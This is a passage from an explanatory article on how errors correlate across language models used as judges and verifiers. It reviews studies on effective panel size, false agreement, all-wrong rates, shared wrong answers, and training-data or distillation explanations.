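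When models agree on a tempting wrong option, their agreement misleads anyone checking the answer, whether the error comes from the question or from the models. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Switching to another verifier won't help if the question misleads nearly every model, but it may help if only a group of related models makes the error.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

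The average error correlation between two judges was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent judges, where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02%.

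"Two votes" is a reasonable summary of that result. Suppose two independent judges each had the panel's average error rate of 32% and, when both were wrong, gave the same label half the time. They would then be wrong on about 10% of the items they agreed on.

Errors were almost as correlated between judges from different families as between judges from the same family, with average correlations of about 0.39 and 0.44. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

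Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which could make the judges look more alike than they would on clear factual questions. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.7 votes, better but still far from nine. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across the datasets. Ambiguity therefore reduces independence among people too, but apparently by less.

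*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern when judges chose the better of two replies. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. Leading models shared fewer errors with weaker open models than with each other. But the panel with the most independent evidence did not always have the most accurate majority vote, presumably because weaker models also made more errors.

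### Why accuracy matters as much as family

Gorbett and colleagues separated the effects of accuracy and correlation. They had 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge fixed claims from five datasets. They took verdicts from the models' text output and from probes trained on the models' internal activity. They used two types of probe to compare the families.

| Measure | Same family | Different families |
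|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first type of probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second type of probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors, but false agreement fell by only about one percentage point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. Changing families mainly affects the part of false agreement due to correlation, not the part that independent errors would produce.

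Two of the families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. To remove this bias, the researchers repeated the comparison without them. With the first type of probe, the part due to correlation was 4.9% of false claims for same-family pairs and 3.8% for cross-family pairs, while the independent part was 4.9% and 5.1%, respectively. Among pairs of similar size, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

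The table below applies the formula to a target model that accepts 20% of false claims. The error rates are illustrative, but the correlations were measured with the first probe.

| Verifier | False claims the verifier accepts | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |
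| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |

Reducing the verifier's error rate from 20% to 15% helps as much as switching to a verifier from another model family. Switching loses most of its benefit if the new verifier makes more errors.

Accuracy also explains almost all of the difference in false agreement between text output and probes. When the researchers adjusted the text verdicts to accept claims as often as the first type of probe did, false agreement was 13.3% for text and 9.1% for probes. The errors were about equally correlated, at 0.25 for text and 0.28 for probes, but the probes made fewer of them.

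Even when false agreement is low, a large share of the claims that two models both accept can be false. For text verdicts, that share was 8% to 37% for the median pair on three datasets, which covered whether one text implies another, yes-or-no questions and the sentiment of film reviews. It was below 3% on a fourth dataset, which contained simple true and false statements. The 37% is the highest of these results, not a general rate for factual claims. These tests paired each false claim with a true one, and the share would be higher in a batch with a higher proportion of false claims.

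False agreement varied much more across individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%, than across families. A user would therefore learn more from testing the particular pair on claims with known answers than from knowing who developed the models.

### All wrong, but not always in the same way

Chen measured the all-wrong rate β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, using a pool of 67 models from 21 providers. The pool included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models now outperform. Chen did not run every model on every test.

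| Task | Questions | All models wrong | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, open answers | 330 | 17 | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% |
| GPQA science questions, four options | 130 | 0 | 0% |
| GPQA science questions, no options | 79 | 10 | 12.7% |

The mathematics result shows that pairwise correlations are not enough to predict how often all the models fail together. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of the 67 models predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.3% of the questions, less than half the actual rate.

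The two GPQA rows are a good test of the effect of format. Chen took 79 questions that had produced no all-wrong cases, removed the multiple-choice options and had five models grade the written answers. The all-wrong rate rose from zero to 12.7%, but this was only ten questions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 22%. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. If 50 models each guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss the right one is less than one in a million. Without options, a model that doesn't know the answer has little chance of guessing it. The higher β therefore doesn't show that the models gave the same wrong answers. They might have given many different ones, which comparing the answers would have revealed.

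Bradley found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. On these, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranged from about 23%, roughly what random choice would produce, to 100%, and was spread fairly evenly between. All 37 models chose the same option on only one question, and 36 did so on another six. In six of these seven cases, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Near-unanimous "errors" therefore sometimes come from faults in the reference, as with the package names missing from Churilov's reference list.

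Kohli's results show the same distinction. All nine judges were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, but they gave the same wrong label on only 29. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels, so comparing their answers would have flagged a possible error even though no judge was right.

*HalluScore* (2026) measures a different kind of overlap, the questions on which two models both hallucinate. Two Qwen models overlapped by 70% and two Claude models by 62%, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%. GPT-5 also hallucinated less, so fewer of its answers could overlap with another model's hallucinations. These figures do not show whether two models invented the same answer, so a user can't work out from them how many hallucinations would be missed by comparing the models' answers.

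### Confident errors and the 9.6% figure

Agreement between models is most misleading when the models share a wrong answer and each gives it consistently. Ding looked for such errors by comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The expected rate of shared errors allows for each model's tendency to favour certain answer positions.

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected match rate |
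|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

On the shared errors, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in about 85% of samples, and the Claude models gave theirs in about 78%. Asking the same model again would usually have produced the same answer, and asking a model from the other family would have seemed to confirm it.

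The samples are small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. All three rows also use the same questions and the same GPT-4.1 answers, so they do not confirm the result independently. Some answers counted as errors may be correct. On one question, all four models answered D when the key gave B, and Ding notes that a minority of GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled.

Tan and colleagues counted something different when they found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors, so their low figure doesn't necessarily contradict these match rates.

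| Study | Questions counted | What counts as a shared error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Both models wrong | Same wrong option out of three | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Both models wrong | Same wrong option, usually out of nine | 42% |
| Ding | Both models wrong | Same wrong option out of three | 50–71% |
| Gorbett and colleagues | More accurate model accepts a false claim | Other model accepts it too | 57–61% |
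| Tan and colleagues | Qwen always gives the same wrong answer | Llama always gives that answer too | 9.6% |

Kim et al. and Ding leave out the errors that a verifier would expose by answering correctly. GPT-4.1 answered about 48% of GPQA questions correctly in Ding's tests, so it probably got about 24 of these 46 wrong. Haiku repeated 10 of those errors (about 42%) and Opus repeated 6 (25%), well below the 67% and 50% in Ding's comparison.

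Tan and colleagues' rate is the product of three shares:

- the share of Qwen's self-consistent errors on which Llama is also wrong
- the share of those on which Llama gives Qwen's answer
- the share of those on which Llama gives it every time

With invented shares of 40%, 60% and 40%, the product would be 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6%, so the 9.6% figure could be correct even if the models matched on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. The actual match rate may be lower, because Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions, which have more possible wrong answers.

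Gorbett and colleagues' rate also starts from one model's errors, but it is about six times as high. One likely reason is that their models could only accept or reject each claim, so two wrong verdicts always matched. The models, their relative sizes and the subjects also differed. Asking a verifier whether Tindeskog was born in 1874 is closer to Gorbett and colleagues' test, while asking when he was born is closer to Tan and colleagues'.

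### What a different model adds

Changing the verifier's family often makes little difference, but two different models can still be much more independent than two answers from one model, even if the models share many errors. Chen compared repeated answers from the best model with answers from different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models.

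A vote among three of the different models was also more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best model. The advantage averaged 2.7 percentage points and ranged from 1 to 5 points across 60 splits of the data. This advantage depended on the models being about equally accurate. When Chen tested all 455 trios from 15 models of mixed quality, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on the harder test and 2 points less accurate on the easier one.

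*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that copies of a single model had an error correlation of 0.68 when forecasting events, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Kohli's nine different models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, although on a different task.

Other models can also help choose among one model's answers. *LLMs as a Jury* compared several ways to pick the best of twelve candidate answers that Qwen3 235B wrote to each question. Across seven benchmarks, choosing by the consensus of several models was 0.5 to 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing the answer Qwen gave most often, and 1 to 27 points more accurate than relying on a single verifier.

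Different models may notice different problems when reviewing long texts. In Song's experiment with planted errors, two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings. Reviews by Claude in a new session shared 46% with those by GPT-5.4 and 37% with those by Gemini. Some of this difference may be because the models report different numbers of problems, but it is consistent with the mixed pair finding more of the planted errors than two reviews by Claude.

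### Shared training text and distillation

One simple explanation for shared errors is that developers train their models on much of the same public text. Kalai and colleagues note that this kind of text contains many factual errors, which models can reproduce. Later training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions. It seems less likely to remove a misprinted birth year for an obscure composer, because the people who rate answers would rarely notice it.

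Evidence that shared text causes the measured overlap is mostly indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similarities in architecture and training from human ratings as possible causes, but does not test them. The correlations may also overstate the similarity between models. Each error is the forecast minus what happened, so all the models' errors on a question include the same outcome, and the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated.

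Another possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. The student model could then learn its teacher's mistakes even if their developers collected different text. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) looked for signs of distillation by trying to make models misstate their identity and by comparing their responses. It concluded that most of the models it tested showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. But similar responses can have other causes, and the tests did not measure shared factual errors, so distillation is a plausible but unproven explanation for the overlap in exam results.

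Evidence from invented names is closer to the case of Tindeskog. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined invented names in code in the programming language Rust. Of the invented names for modules (units of code within a package), 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented names. The researchers suspect that gaps in the training text lead models to confuse the same modules, while the other inventions depend more on the particular request. Churilov could not determine whether the large overlap between DeepSeek's and GPT's invented package names came from shared training data or from similar naming habits.

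Different models' citations overlap less. Naser found that, for most pairs of models, only 15% to 25% of their combined titles were produced by both models, and this count includes real papers. How often models invent the same thing therefore seems to depend on the type of content.

Exam questions usually have only a few tempting wrong answers, so the exam results are probably a better guide to how often models would agree on Tindeskog's nationality than on his birth year.

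None of these studies changed the training text while keeping the rest of a model's training the same. An experiment could plant a false birth year for Tindeskog, 1874, in the training text of two models from different families and leave it out for two otherwise identical models. If both models trained on the planted text answered 1874 and the other two gave different years or abstained, the planted text would be the cause. Training a fifth model on answers from one of the first two would show whether distillation passes the error on.
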